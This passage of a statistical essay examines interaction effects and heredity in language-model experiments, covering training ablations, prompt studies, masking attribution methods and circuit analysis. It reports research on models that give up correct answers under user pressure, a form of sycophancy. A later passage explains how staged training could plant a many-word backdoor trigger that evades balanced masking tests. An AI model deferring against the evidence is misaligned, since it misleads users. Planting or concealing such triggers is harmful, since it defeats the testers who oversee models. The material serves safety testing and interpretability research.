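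The gate interacted with three of its four partners, and three of the six pairs among the other factors interacted. These counts are far too small to show that factors without active main effects interact more often, but they give no reason to ignore such factors. Without the correction for fifteen comparisons, the margin would be about 0.0027. The SH interaction would then also count as active, making four of the six pairs, and the gate would still have no active main effect.

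An engineer who dropped the gate because of its flat average would have lost half of the interactions. The largest of these is with Muon, and the usual addition and subtraction gives the gate's effect at each setting:

gate's effect with Muon: 0.0018 + 0.0116 = +0.0134

gate's effect without Muon: 0.0018 − 0.0116 = −0.0098

So the gate hurts a model trained with Muon and helps one trained without it. Adding the gate's other three interactions gives its effect in any combination of settings, if interactions among three or more factors are negligible. The effect ranges from −0.023 at best, with experts and extra normalization but neither Muon nor DeltaNet, to +0.027 at worst, with those four settings reversed. Both are larger in magnitude than the average benefit of extra normalization, a factor that any screening by main effects would keep.

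These interactions are small next to the main gains, and Sengupta rightly concludes that the improvements are mostly additive. But the interactions aren't noise, since the estimates from the two seeds have a correlation of 0.94 across the ten pairs.

An analyst with only the first seed would have missed all of these interactions. Applied to that seed, Lenth's method gives a standard deviation of about 0.020 per run, nearly six times the value from repeated runs. The resulting margin of error is about 0.026, so only E, M and H count as active, and none of the ten interactions does. Sengupta attributes the high estimate to so many of the effects being real that their spread is a poor guide to the noise. Li's count used the same method, so it would have recorded this experiment as having no interactions.

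### Whether the gate is really involved

Each pairwise estimate is also an estimate of a three-factor interaction, which makes the gate's interactions hard to interpret. GM, for example, is an alias of SEH. Hierarchy favors GM because it involves fewer factors, but heredity favors SEH because S, E and H all have active main effects and G does not. The same conflict arises for GE and GS, whose aliases, MSH and MEH, also contain only active factors.

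Li's rates allow the same rough comparison as for the tester's AB and CD. They are 15% for three-factor interactions with all three main effects active and 4.5% for two-factor interactions with one active parent, so the odds in favor of SEH over GM are

(0.15 × 0.955) / (0.045 × 0.85) ≈ 4 to 1

An analyst who believed those odds in all three cases would conclude that the gate does nothing and that dropping it is free.

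Sengupta also trained two models that test this conclusion. One had none of the five changes, a combination outside the sixteen, and the other had only the gate. Adding the gate lowered the loss by 0.019 at the first seed. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.005 if their errors are independent. The drop is nearly four times that, so the gate can't be inert.

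The interpretation that attributes the effects to pairs of factors fails the same check. If there were no interactions among three or more factors, the estimates from the first seed would predict that adding the gate to the plain model raises the loss by 0.0007. The measured change differs from that prediction by 0.020, again nearly four times the noise, so some interactions among three or more factors must be present. The discrepancy is a sum of sixteen terms, one for each such interaction, including GMSEH, which is aliased with the mean. It could therefore come from one large interaction or many small ones.

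Training the other sixteen combinations would settle the matter. Sengupta could have trained all 32 combinations once within the same 32-run budget, with the same precision for each effect and no aliasing. That would have left no runs for the repeats that exposed the error in Lenth's estimate, but five runs of the model with only DeltaNet, which Sengupta trained anyway, would have given a rough estimate of the noise instead.

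All of these results come from one small experiment on training loss. The models used about 51 million parameters at a time and saw 300 million tokens. Nobody knows whether training choices interact similarly when the response is a rate of deception or of harmful advice.

### Pressure on a model to agree

The prompt experiment is closer to a safety question. In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) studied whether pressure from a user makes a model give up a correct answer. They tested six models from 2025 on about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese.

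The first of their five factors was the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which told the model to put either accuracy or the user's satisfaction first. The other four were kinds of pressure in the user's message:

- directive control, a demand for obedience
- personal derogation, a suggestion that failing to give the wanted answer would prove the model less capable than people claim
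- conditional approval, a promise of trust and continued use in return for the preferred answer
- reality denial, an instruction to set aside rules and conflicting evidence

The experiment covered all 32 combinations of factor levels, so no effects were aliased. The response variables were accuracy and deference. To measure deference, the user's message named a wrong answer, and a separate model judged whether the tested model accepted it.

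An and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each model and response, using balanced coding and measuring effects on the log-odds scale. Each regression included the five main effects and the interaction of each kind of pressure with the system prompt. The table below shows how many of those interactions were active at p < 0.05, grouped by their parent main effects. It leaves out GPT-5's accuracy because all five main effects were active, so no interaction could violate heredity.

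| Model | Accuracy, both parents active | Accuracy, one active | Deference, both active | Deference, one active | Deference, neither active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | – |
| GPT-5 | left out | left out | 1 of 4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-Max | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | – | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | – |
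| Qwen3-8B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | – |
| Total | 9 of 13 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 11 | 1 of 1 |

Across both responses, interactions were active in 12 of 25 pairs with two active parents and 5 of 18 pairs with one. Of the 18 active interactions, 67% had two active parents, 28% had one and 6% had none. Weese and colleagues found 65%, 30% and 5% in their sample of response surface experiments. The sample here is too narrow to expect such a close match, because four of the six models belong to one family, all six answered the same questions, and every interaction counted involves the system prompt.

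The tendency also differs by response. For accuracy, pairs with two active parents interacted more than twice as often as pairs with one. For deference, the two rates were about the same (25% and 27%), so knowing the main effects would not have helped a tester guess which pairs interacted.

### Reality denial under two system prompts

Some of the exceptions are large enough to matter to anyone testing a chatbot. An and colleagues describe reality denial as the kind of pressure that carries over best from model to model, yet it has no active main effect on Gemini's deference. Its coefficient is 0.1030, and its interaction with the system prompt is −0.5366. Since the codes run from −1 to +1, adding the pressure changes the log-odds by twice the relevant sum:

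under the accuracy prompt: 2 × (0.1030 + 0.5366) = +1.28

under the satisfaction prompt: 2 × (0.1030 − 0.5366) = −0.87

Reality denial therefore multiplies the odds that Gemini accepts the wrong answer by 3.6 when the developer has asked for accuracy, but cuts them by more than half when the developer has asked for a satisfied user. A tester who averaged over the two system prompts would have dismissed this factor, even though it weakens the instruction to be accurate, which a careful developer would give.

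In Qwen3-Max, the same pressure multiplies the odds by about 5 under the accuracy prompt and roughly halves them under the other prompt. The system prompt has no active main effect but takes part in all three active interactions. A tester who held the system prompt constant after seeing that it had little effect on average would have missed all three interactions.

The third of those interactions, between the system prompt and personal derogation, is the only one in the table for which neither main effect is significant. Derogation raises the odds of deference by about a quarter under the accuracy prompt and lowers them by more than half under the satisfaction prompt. The interaction has p < 0.001, so it is unlikely to be a false positive even among 44 tests.

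It is less certain that the interaction has no active parents. The system prompt's coefficient is 0.3481, larger in magnitude than the interaction's −0.2718. It misses significance only because its standard error is more than twice the interaction's, as the two p-values imply. In the other five models, the system prompt has a clear effect in the same direction. With more data, its effect would probably become active here too, and weak heredity would hold.

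A bigger problem is that the regression leaves out all interactions among the four kinds of pressure. An and colleagues estimated nine of the 31 effects that the full factorial supports. They had 32 versions of some 30,000 questions, which is enough data to estimate the rest.

The omission removes most of the cases that could test weak heredity. Across all pairs of factors in the same eleven regressions, there are eight in which neither factor has an active main effect. Three of these are for Gemini's accuracy, where derogation, conditional approval and reality denial all appear to have no main effect. Two more involve derogation in the deference results for Gemini and Qwen3-Max. The last three pair derogation with conditional approval in the deference results for the smaller Qwen models. The regressions test only one of these eight interactions, and it was active.

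An insult and a promise of approval might well change a model's answers when combined, even if neither does alone. The answers needed to detect this have already been collected, so researchers could estimate the missing interaction terms by adding them to the equation, without running new queries.

### Screening in prompt studies

Most researchers who study many prompt ingredients don't test every combination, and they rely on heredity, usually without naming it, when choosing what to study further. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) studied how ordinary differences in the way patients phrase a question change a model's diagnosis. In a pilot on exam questions, they tested seven prompt changes one at a time. They left some other candidate factors out of the main study because those factors were hard to isolate or had no strong effect.

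The study notes that a weak result shows only that one wording of the factor had little effect in that setting. It also suggests searching later for interactions among prompt factors, though that search would have to bring back the factors set aside in the pilot.

In the pilot, rewriting the question in the first person lowered accuracy on one exam only slightly, from 59.9% to 59.6%. Yet 15.2% of all answers switched between correct and incorrect, with about 7.5% becoming correct and about 7.8% becoming incorrect. If the rewriting caused those switches, its effect depends heavily on the question. However, some switches must be due to chance, because the model sampled its answers at random. Running the original prompt twice would show how many.

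The pilot's ranking of factors also didn't carry over to the main study. In the pilot, changes to content had larger effects than changes to tone. In the main study, the researchers rewrote 2,697 real patient questions to remove distracting content, messy format or emotional tone. Removing content alone made little difference, while removing tone or format alone made more. The two studies used different questions and measures, so both results can hold. But a team that dropped the weakest group of factors after the pilot would have dropped tone, which mattered more than content in the main study.

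Li and colleagues attribute the full shift to interactions across content, format and tone, because no single group reproduces it. That doesn't follow, since three effects that simply add up would also produce a total larger than any one of them. Their conditions do allow a proper test for interactions. Removing messy format, emotional tone, both or neither from the raw questions gives a complete two-by-two table. Removing distracting content, format and tone together, all three or none gives another.

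### Fifteen instructions in twenty-one prompts

In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) screened 15 instructions that people add to prompts for math problems, such as "think step by step" or "define variables and set up equations". Every prompt contained exactly three of them, because models perform poorly when given too many instructions at once. They tested only 21 of the 455 possible prompts on the open model Llama 3.1 8B, with 200 problems each.

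They first ran a pilot that added each instruction alone to a plain prompt. They used it to estimate likely effect sizes when planning the 21 prompts, but kept all 15 instructions regardless of the results. This avoids irreversibly dropping a factor based on one-at-a-time evidence.

The experiment cannot measure every pairwise interaction. Fifteen instructions form 105 pairs, but each prompt contains three instructions, and therefore three pairs, so 21 prompts can include at most 63 pairs. At least 42 pairs never appear together, and no analysis can recover their combined effects. Xie and colleagues note that one instruction can strengthen, weaken or cancel another, but they fit only main effects and acknowledge that their method does not solve the interaction problem.

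Because the number of instructions in a prompt is fixed, adding one requires removing another. The estimated main effect of "think step by step" therefore compares it with the other instructions rather than with no instruction.

The study did not test for interactions, but its results provide some evidence of them. The model ran with random sampling switched off and always answered the same 200 problems, so a repeated prompt should give the same score. Any variation that the main effects don't explain must then come from how the instructions combine, at least for those problems. Xie and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing the 21 prompts, and the main effects left 5% to 26% of the variation unexplained across the nine.

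Those shares look modest, but with 21 prompts the main effects would explain about 70% of the variation even in random scores. After a standard correction for this, the main effects account for between 13% and 83% of the variation. The screening results also depended on the choice of prompts. Two analyses of the same data both identified between zero and four of the same instructions as important, depending on the design.

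Finally, Xie and colleagues combined the three instructions that looked best in each design and tested them on new problems. The largest gain over a plain prompt was 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6. Combining the three that looked worst lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points in eight of the nine designs. Xie and colleagues suggest that there was little room for improvement because the plain prompt already scored about 83%. The gain would also be small if the instructions helped separately but interfered with each other when combined. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the three instructions singly and in pairs on the same problems.

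### Interactions among the winners only

A common compromise is to screen many factors and then study interactions among the strongest. In *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, Malmqvist (2026) did this with 100 adjectives, inserting random combinations of them into prompts for five older models. Malmqvist measured each adjective's influence by its Shapley value, which averages the change the adjective makes over many sets of other adjectives, and then studied interactions among only the top five for each model.

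Testing only pairs of selected adjectives in effect assumes strong heredity. A hundred adjectives form 4,950 pairs, but the five selected form only ten. Malmqvist found strong interactions among the selected adjectives in GPT-4o-mini, the larger model, including some that reversed an adjective's effect. That makes the 4,940 unexamined pairs more worth examining. The Shapley value can also hide an adjective that helps in some combinations and hurts in others, because it averages over them.

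Malmqvist defends the selection by arguing that a few adjectives have most of the influence. The figures support this only weakly. For the small model phi-3, the top ten of the hundred adjectives accounted for 13% of the total influence, compared with the 10% expected if all had equal influence. The share for Llama 3 70B was 29% on the same benchmark but 14% on a second one.

The top ten adjectives also differed between the two benchmarks. For each of these models, the two lists shared only one adjective, which is the average overlap between two random draws of ten from a hundred. An adjective that failed the screening on one benchmark could easily have passed it on the other.

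### A full factorial with unreported interactions

Running every combination of factors doesn't reveal interactions if the analysis leaves them out. In *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments*, Yu, Zhao and Zhu (2026) asked a DeepSeek model to prove a standard result in statistics. They tested all 16 combinations of four prompt factors and collected eight answers for each combination. They scored each answer for completeness and subtracted a penalty for length.

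Yu and colleagues were interested in two factors: whether the description of the model's role came before or after the problem, and whether the prompt contained formulas. The other two factors, prompt length and the precision of the role description, were background conditions. The researchers treated interactions with these conditions as a nuisance to remove, and chose a design in which those interactions cannot distort the main effects of the first two factors.

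In their coding, each reported coefficient is half of the main effect. Moving the role description lowered the score by 0.11, and adding formulas raised it by 0.57, on a scale where a complete proof earns six points. They conclude that neither choice matters enough to justify much effort.

For the role description, this conclusion depends on its effect being similar in long and short prompts. A placement that gained a full point in long prompts and lost slightly more in short ones would also average about −0.11. That difference would matter to a manager who writes only long prompts, but a design that keeps the interaction from biasing the average does not reveal it.

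Yu and colleagues already have the data to estimate all six two-factor interactions as precisely as the main effects. If they published the 16 cell averages, anyone could compute these estimates and count how often the interactions follow effect heredity. Very few prompt experiments allow that count, and this one would do so with no aliased or omitted terms.

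## Interactions among the parts of a prompt

To explain a model's answer to one prompt, researchers treat every word as a factor and let a computer choose which words to hide in each run. They estimate far more interactions this way than a factorial experiment with a few chosen ingredients can. One group used these estimates to measure how often large interactions have active parents, and then built a faster search method based on the result.

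### One sentence as a factorial experiment

In a masking experiment, each word of the prompt is either present or replaced by a placeholder that carries no information. A ten-word prompt has 1,024 masked versions, and a 100-word prompt has about 10³⁰. The measured response is a score, such as the log-odds that a model classifies a review as positive. For models that write text, researchers usually measure how likely the model is to still produce its original answer.

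Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". With "never" masked, the model's verdict changes from positive to negative. Suppose the log-odds of a positive verdict are:

| | "fails" masked | "fails" present |
|---|---|---|
| "never" masked | 2 | −2 |
| "never" present | −2 | 2 |

Neither word has a main effect, and the interaction is 4. This is XOR with its outputs swapped, so a double negative can produce a parentless interaction in ordinary English. The cancellation was not exact in the real model, where methods that score words one at a time gave both "never" and "fails" positive scores. But those scores don't show that each word reverses the effect of the other.

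Both SPEX and its successor describe the results with Fourier coefficients. If S is the set of words left in the prompt and f(S) is the score, the coefficient for a group of words T is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ (−1)^|S∩T| × f(S)

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ masked versions. These are the effects of balanced coding under another name. A word that is present counts as −1 and a masked word as +1, so F(T) is half the corresponding effect, with its sign reversed if T contains an odd number of words. For the double negative, F = (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2, which is half of 4.

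### Searching without heredity

A 100-word prompt has about 79 million effects that involve five words or fewer. SPEX finds the large ones with roughly 20,000 model calls. It assumes sparsity, but not that large interactions have large parents.

SPEX starts with a fractional factorial of 256 masked prompts, chosen at random subject to an algebraic rule. As in any such fraction, the results give only the sum of the effects in each group of aliases. SPEX then repeats the fraction many times, each time reversing the settings of a different subset of words. This is foldover, the technique that separated AB from CD in the experiment with four prompt ingredients. Reversing a subset changes the sign of an effect if the subset contains an odd number of that effect's words, so each effect has its own pattern of sign changes across the repeats.

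Kang and colleagues take the reversals from an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages from noisy transmissions. If a group contains only one large effect, its sign pattern identifies the words involved, even with some noise, but a second large effect garbles the pattern. SPEX therefore uses three different random fractions, since two effects that share a group in one are unlikely to share a group in the others. It can then use effects it has already identified to help decode the remaining groups.

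None of these steps requires a main effect, so a parentless interaction is as easy to find as any other of the same size. The main restriction is the number of interacting words, because the published experiments use settings designed for interactions among up to about five words.

Kang and colleagues judge the results by *faithfulness*, which is how much of the variation in the model's score across random masks the estimated effects explain. SPEX was about 20% more faithful than methods that score single words. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the largest three-way interaction SPEX found was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

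Interpreting these interactions is harder. According to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), SPEX describes a model's behavior accurately, but researchers still have difficulty interpreting complex combinations of words. A safety tester with a list of 200 coefficients still has to work out which ones describe worrying behavior.

### ProxySPEX

Twenty thousand calls per prompt is expensive for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number about tenfold by adding an assumption close to heredity, namely that a large interaction usually comes with large effects for smaller groups of the same words. The method has four steps:

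1. Mask a random half of the words, on average, record the model's score, and repeat with new random masks.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to these scores.
3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees and keep the largest, typically about 200.
4. Optionally, re-estimate those coefficients by regression on the original scores.

A decision tree predicts the score from a sequence of questions about which words are present. The fitting algorithm chooses the question that most improves the prediction, splits the data by the answer, and repeats this in each part. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier trees.

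This search relies on something like weak heredity. Once the algorithm has split on a word with a main effect, it can detect other words whose effects differ between the two parts. But in the double-negative table, splitting on either word alone doesn't improve the prediction, which gives no basis for choosing either word for the first split. Hamada and Wu's procedure has the same weakness because it considers only interactions with an active parent.

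The shortcut works well when an interaction's parents are present. Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews, two question-answering data sets, and images with captions, with between 60 and 512 features per example. It was 15% to 25% more faithful than a regression on single features, and it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. Computing time fell by less, about threefold for the reviews and fivefold for the captions.

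A tester learns little about a complete prompt from faithfulness over random masks, though. In a 300-word prompt, 95% of random masks leave between 133 and 167 words, so the experiment almost never includes anything close to the original text. Butler and colleagues partly address this with a second test, where they start from the full input and remove the features that each method ranks as most important. Removing the features chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by the regression.

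### Measuring how often interactions are nested

Butler and colleagues support their assumption with measurements on 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They ran SPEX on each until its faithfulness exceeded 0.9, took the *k* largest coefficients, and calculated three rates for various values of *k*. The measurement isn't circular because SPEX doesn't assume nesting.

- The *direct subset rate* removes one word at a time from each group in the top *k* and records the share of the resulting smaller groups that are also in the top *k*. It then averages these shares over all *k* coefficients.
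- The *staircase rate* is the share of coefficients that can be built up one word at a time without leaving the top *k*.
- The *strong hierarchy rate* is the share for which every smaller group of the same words is in the top *k*.

The direct subset rate stayed above 80%, and the staircase rate was close to 100%. The strong hierarchy rate fell somewhat as *k* grew, but Butler and colleagues still consider it strongly in favor of nesting.

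These rates make heredity look more reliable than it is, because they include the overall mean and the main effects. Removing the only word from a main effect leaves the mean, which is nearly always among the largest coefficients, so main effects almost always count as nested. Butler and colleagues illustrate their first measure with a function that has four coefficients, for the mean, word 1, word 2, and the pair of words 1 and 3. The next table compares this function with two other simple ones.

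| Large coefficients | Direct subset rate | Staircase rate | Strong hierarchy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 1, 2, pair 1–3 | 7/8 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Mean, 1, 2, pair 3–4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Mean, 1, 2, pair 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the only interaction lacks one parent and so violates strong heredity, yet the direct subset rate is 88%. In the second row, the only interaction has no parents, yet all three rates are 75%. With 18 main effects instead of two, all three rates would be 95%.

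For example, if half of the top coefficients were main effects or the mean, the other half were pairs, and the staircase rate were exactly 100%, a direct subset rate of 80% would mean that only one pair in five had both parents and the other four had one each. The strong hierarchy rate would then be 60%. Butler and colleagues probably found a higher rate than that, so the real share of pairs with a missing parent is probably smaller than four in five. They could show the real share by publishing the three rates for interactions alone.

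The staircase rate is better evidence for weak heredity, because a parentless pair always lowers it. But a rate "close to 100%" still allows some exceptions. With 200 coefficients, half of them interactions, a staircase rate of 98% would mean that 4% of the interactions had no chain of smaller terms. In industrial experiments, Weese and colleagues found that about 5% of interactions had no active main effect.

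A high rate also doesn't show that the parents are large enough to find in a small experiment. Like the two-word AND in the third row of the table, an AND of eight words scores 100% on all three measures, but each of its main effects is only 0.008. The rates compare coefficients with one another, whereas a tester needs to know whether a main effect is larger than the noise.

The choice of tasks may also have favored nesting. The models were DistilBERT, a small network that classified film reviews, and CLIP, which scores how well a caption matches an image. In a long review, many words are separate evidence for or against the film, so most of those words should have main effects. Whether a chatbot refuses a request may depend much more on how words combine. Nobody has published these rates for refusals or deception.

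### When the assumption fails

Butler and colleagues also tested their trees on an artificial function without nesting, which had ten randomly chosen groups of five features, each with a single five-way coefficient and no smaller terms. The trees performed poorly. The algorithm would have to split on four of a group's features in a row before any improvement appeared. A two-word XOR should be easier to find, because one lucky split on either word makes the other word's effect visible, and a model with thousands of trees has many chances to make that split. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

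If the trees miss a large effect, they will predict the results for new masks poorly, which gives the tester some warning. But this warning fails for behaviors that need many words. Eight particular words are all present in only one of every 256 random masks, so missing their joint effect completely would barely lower the faithfulness score.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy called ProxySHAP. It also fits trees, but it can then estimate interactions in what the trees leave unexplained. When every masked version is observed, this correction recovers the exact interactions, whether or not they have parents. ProxySHAP was more accurate than ProxySPEX across 54 data sets.

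With realistic amounts of data, the correction can add more noise than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of samples is much larger than *n*^(*k*−1), where *n* is the number of features and *k* is the number that interact. For a 300-word prompt, that threshold is 300 for pairs of words but about 8 billion for groups of five. Their artificial test functions are sums of AND terms, which are fully nested under balanced coding, so these tests don't show how ProxySHAP performs on a function like the one ProxySPEX failed on.

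Some interpretable networks enforce heredity. GAMI-Net, for example, fits main effects first and admits a pairwise interaction only if at least one of its parents is in the model. This makes the model easier to read, but the nesting in the fitted model isn't evidence of nesting in the data, just as it isn't when JMP users add parent terms as instructed. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses SPEX to extract interactions from a large pretrained model. In regression tasks, the resulting additive models had a better average rank than those whose interactions were chosen by FAST or RuleFit, two established selection methods.

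### AND and OR interactions

A separate line of research describes prompts in baseline coding, with the fully masked prompt as the reference. The AND interaction for a group of words S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|S′|) × v(S′)

where v is the model's score and the sum runs over every subset S′ of S, including the empty one. For two words this is v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither). Researchers often split the score into two parts and describe the second with OR interactions, which apply when at least one word in the group is present. They choose the split that needs the fewest terms.

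Lou and colleagues used this method to compare open language models from several families. They selected ten words from each prompt so they could run all 1,024 masked versions. Each pair of models shared 2 to 22 interactions per prompt, while 58 to 78 were not shared. The shared interactions involved fewer words and had larger effects. Among the more advanced models, shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the prediction score.

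These results show that models tend to agree on interactions among few words, which is sometimes relevant to hierarchy. They aren't relevant to heredity because they don't show whether those interactions have parents. An AND has no parents in baseline coding but is fully nested in balanced coding, so a count of AND terms can't confirm or refute the rates in *ProxySPEX*.

Lou and colleagues also found that the effects of unshared interactions mostly cancel one another, which they interpret as a sign of noise. But some meaningful interactions cancel too. In the double-negative table, the two words have baseline effects of −4 each and an AND interaction of +8, which sum to zero. Effects also cancel when one cue fully suppresses another. A safety analyst who discarded canceling interactions as noise could therefore lose the evidence of a suppressing cue.

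Interactions can also be sensitive to formatting. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed only the formatting, such as letter case and separators, of multiple-choice prompts for 50 open models. When such a change altered the model's answer, about half of the large interactions reversed sign. Many were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. In one example, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" moved the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.52 to −0.06, while the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" stayed near 0.6.

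Interactions among many words were the least stable, but this may be partly due to the coding. An AND interaction among *k* words adds and subtracts 2^*k* scores. If each score shifts independently with standard deviation σ, the interaction shifts with standard deviation σ × 2^(*k*/2), which is 2σ for two words and 32σ for ten. In balanced coding, all effects have the same standard error, which is why Kang and colleagues chose Fourier coefficients. Repeating the formatting experiment with balanced effects would show how much of the instability comes from the models.

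### Why training may favor nested functions

The way networks are trained gives a theoretical reason to expect nesting. Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error most quickly. If a function has a main effect, the network can learn that first and then build on it. But learning about only some of the inputs doesn't reduce the error when the function is a pure parity, where the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of inputs are present.

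Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, demonstrated the difference with 30 inputs coded as −1 or +1. They trained the same five-layer network on two functions:

staircase: x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀

parity: x₁x₂⋯x₁₀

The network learned the staircase almost perfectly, acquiring the terms in order of size. It did no better than guessing on the parity. Both functions contain the same ten-way interaction, but only the staircase has smaller terms leading up to it.

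Abbe and colleagues require every interaction in a staircase function to contain an active term with exactly one input fewer. Chipman and JMP use this chain version of weak heredity. Abbe and colleagues prove that a network can learn such functions efficiently, though the proof covers a special architecture trained one layer at a time. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) gives a looser condition for two-layer networks, in which each new term may introduce at most one input absent from earlier terms. A lone XOR fails both conditions because its first term introduces two inputs at once.

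*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) gives a different explanation that applies to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It uses *average sensitivity*, the average number of positions in the input where a single flip would change the answer. Hahn and Rofin prove that when a transformer computes a highly sensitive function of a long input, tiny changes to its weights usually stop it from computing that function. Training is therefore unlikely to find such weights.

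Recent experiments are consistent with this. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers and simpler feedforward networks on parities of increasing size. The transformers were less affected by noisy labels, but they had more difficulty learning complex parities and improved less with more data. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that noise in the inputs can also lead transformers to learn a simpler function than the intended one. Such noise most weakens interactions among many inputs. If each input has a 10% chance of being flipped, a main effect shrinks to 80% of its size, a two-way interaction to 64%, and an eight-way interaction to 17%.

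However, the theory is strongest for parities of many inputs, and the heredity rule mostly concerns pairs. The average sensitivity is 1 for a single word, 1 for a two-word AND, 2 for a two-word XOR, and 300 for a parity over all the words of a 300-word prompt. By this measure, a two-word XOR is barely more difficult than a two-word AND. Hahn and Rofin note that transformers learn parities of a few inputs well. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) states that the number of examples needed for a two-input parity is roughly proportional to the length of the input. So the theory implies that parentless interactions among many words are unlikely, but it gives little assurance about pairs.

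The theory can also underestimate what networks learn. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialized transformers are biased against sensitive functions, and reports that the bias persists after training. The same theory predicts that transformers can't effectively learn to output the first bit of their input, but they do learn this at practical input lengths.

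### Fine-tuning and deliberate training

A developer or an attacker can get a network to learn a large parity in at least two ways. The first is to change how often the inputs occur. The staircase results assume that each input is present half the time, but most words are rare in real text. If each of eight inputs is present in 10% of the training examples, adding one of them changes the average response of an eight-way parity by 0.8⁷ = 0.21, instead of zero, so the network has main effects to learn from. Paren cites a 2020 proof by Daniely and Malach that networks can learn parities from unevenly distributed inputs.

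This also weakens the link between the theory and masking experiments. A function can have strong parents in the training data, where its words are rare, and none in a balanced experiment, which masks half of the words. So even if training always produces functions that are nested in the training data, a balanced experiment on the finished model can still show an interaction without parents.

The second way is to supervise intermediate steps. An eight-way parity is a chain of seven two-input XORs, and a network can learn each one separately. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves that fine-tuning a one-layer transformer this way teaches it large parities, ANDs and ORs, whether through supervised examples or reinforcement learning that rewards each correct step. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*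 (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee for parity when the model writes out its steps.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer trained in stages can learn to compute the parity of a large share of its inputs internally, without writing out the steps. It also shows that without intermediate supervision, no standard iterative training method could do better than chance with a practical amount of data. An attacker who trained a model in stages could give it a trigger that depends on many words, none of which has a main effect in a balanced experiment.

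Ordinary fine-tuning is less likely to produce such a trigger by accident. Lyu and colleagues explain that a reward that depends only on the final answer provides almost no information about which inputs belong to a large parity. Their proofs concern strings of bits and a one-layer model, so they don't show how easily someone could plant a parity of words in a full-sized chatbot. A network can, however, learn a two-word XOR from ordinary examples without supervised steps.

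## Backup components and XOR features inside networks

A tester can mask words without looking inside the network. To learn how the network produces an answer, researchers instead use its internal parts as factors. In a transformer, each layer has several *attention heads*, which move information between words, and a block of neurons called an *MLP*. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running total, and the network converts the final total into a score, or *logit*, for each possible next word.

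To *ablate* a head, a researcher replaces its output with zeros, its average output, or its output on an unrelated text. If the network's answer barely changes, the researcher usually concludes that the head doesn't matter for the task. This tests one head at a time, starting from the intact network.

### Noising and denoising

*Activation patching* is a more specific test that uses two closely matched prompts. A common example is the *indirect-object task*, in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, "Alice" replaces the second "John", so "Mary" is no longer the clear answer.

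*Noising* runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces one component's output with its output from the corrupted prompt. *Denoising* does the reverse. If we call a component present when its output is clean, noising removes one component from the intact system, and denoising adds one to the empty system. Noising therefore misses OR gates, and denoising misses AND gates.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, prove this for the connections between components, which they call edges. They note that most methods for finding a *circuit*, the small part of a network that performs a task, use noising alone. ACDC, a greedy method, finds only one of the two edges into a two-input OR gate. It permanently deletes the first edge it tests because the second still works, then keeps the second because nothing is left to replace it. The search order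 therefore determines which edge it keeps. EAP, a faster method, misses both because it estimates each edge's effect with all the others in place.

Chen and colleagues ran both tests and sorted the edges by the results. An edge that only noising detects belongs to an AND gate, an edge that only denoising detects belongs to an OR gate, and an edge that both detect is additive. They tried this on GPT-2 small with the indirect-object task, a task that involves completing a range of years, and a task that involves making a pronoun agree with its noun.

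To check the groups on the indirect-object task, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component and measured how far the model's predicted probabilities moved (the KL divergence). Removing two AND edges had about the same effect as removing one, while removing two additive edges had a much larger effect than removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this is weak confirmation because they had put those edges in the OR group for having a small effect under noising.

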